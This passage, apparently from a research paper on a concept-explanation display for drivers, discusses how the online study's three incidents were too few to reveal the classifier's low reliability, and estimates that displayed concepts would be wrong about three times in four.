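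Participants in the online study also learned about only three incidents, too few to discover how reliable the concepts were. A driver who used the display for months would find out. If the classifier performed in daily use as it did on the held-out scenes, a displayed concept would be wrong about three times out of four, and the driver might stop looking at the display before it gave a useful warning.
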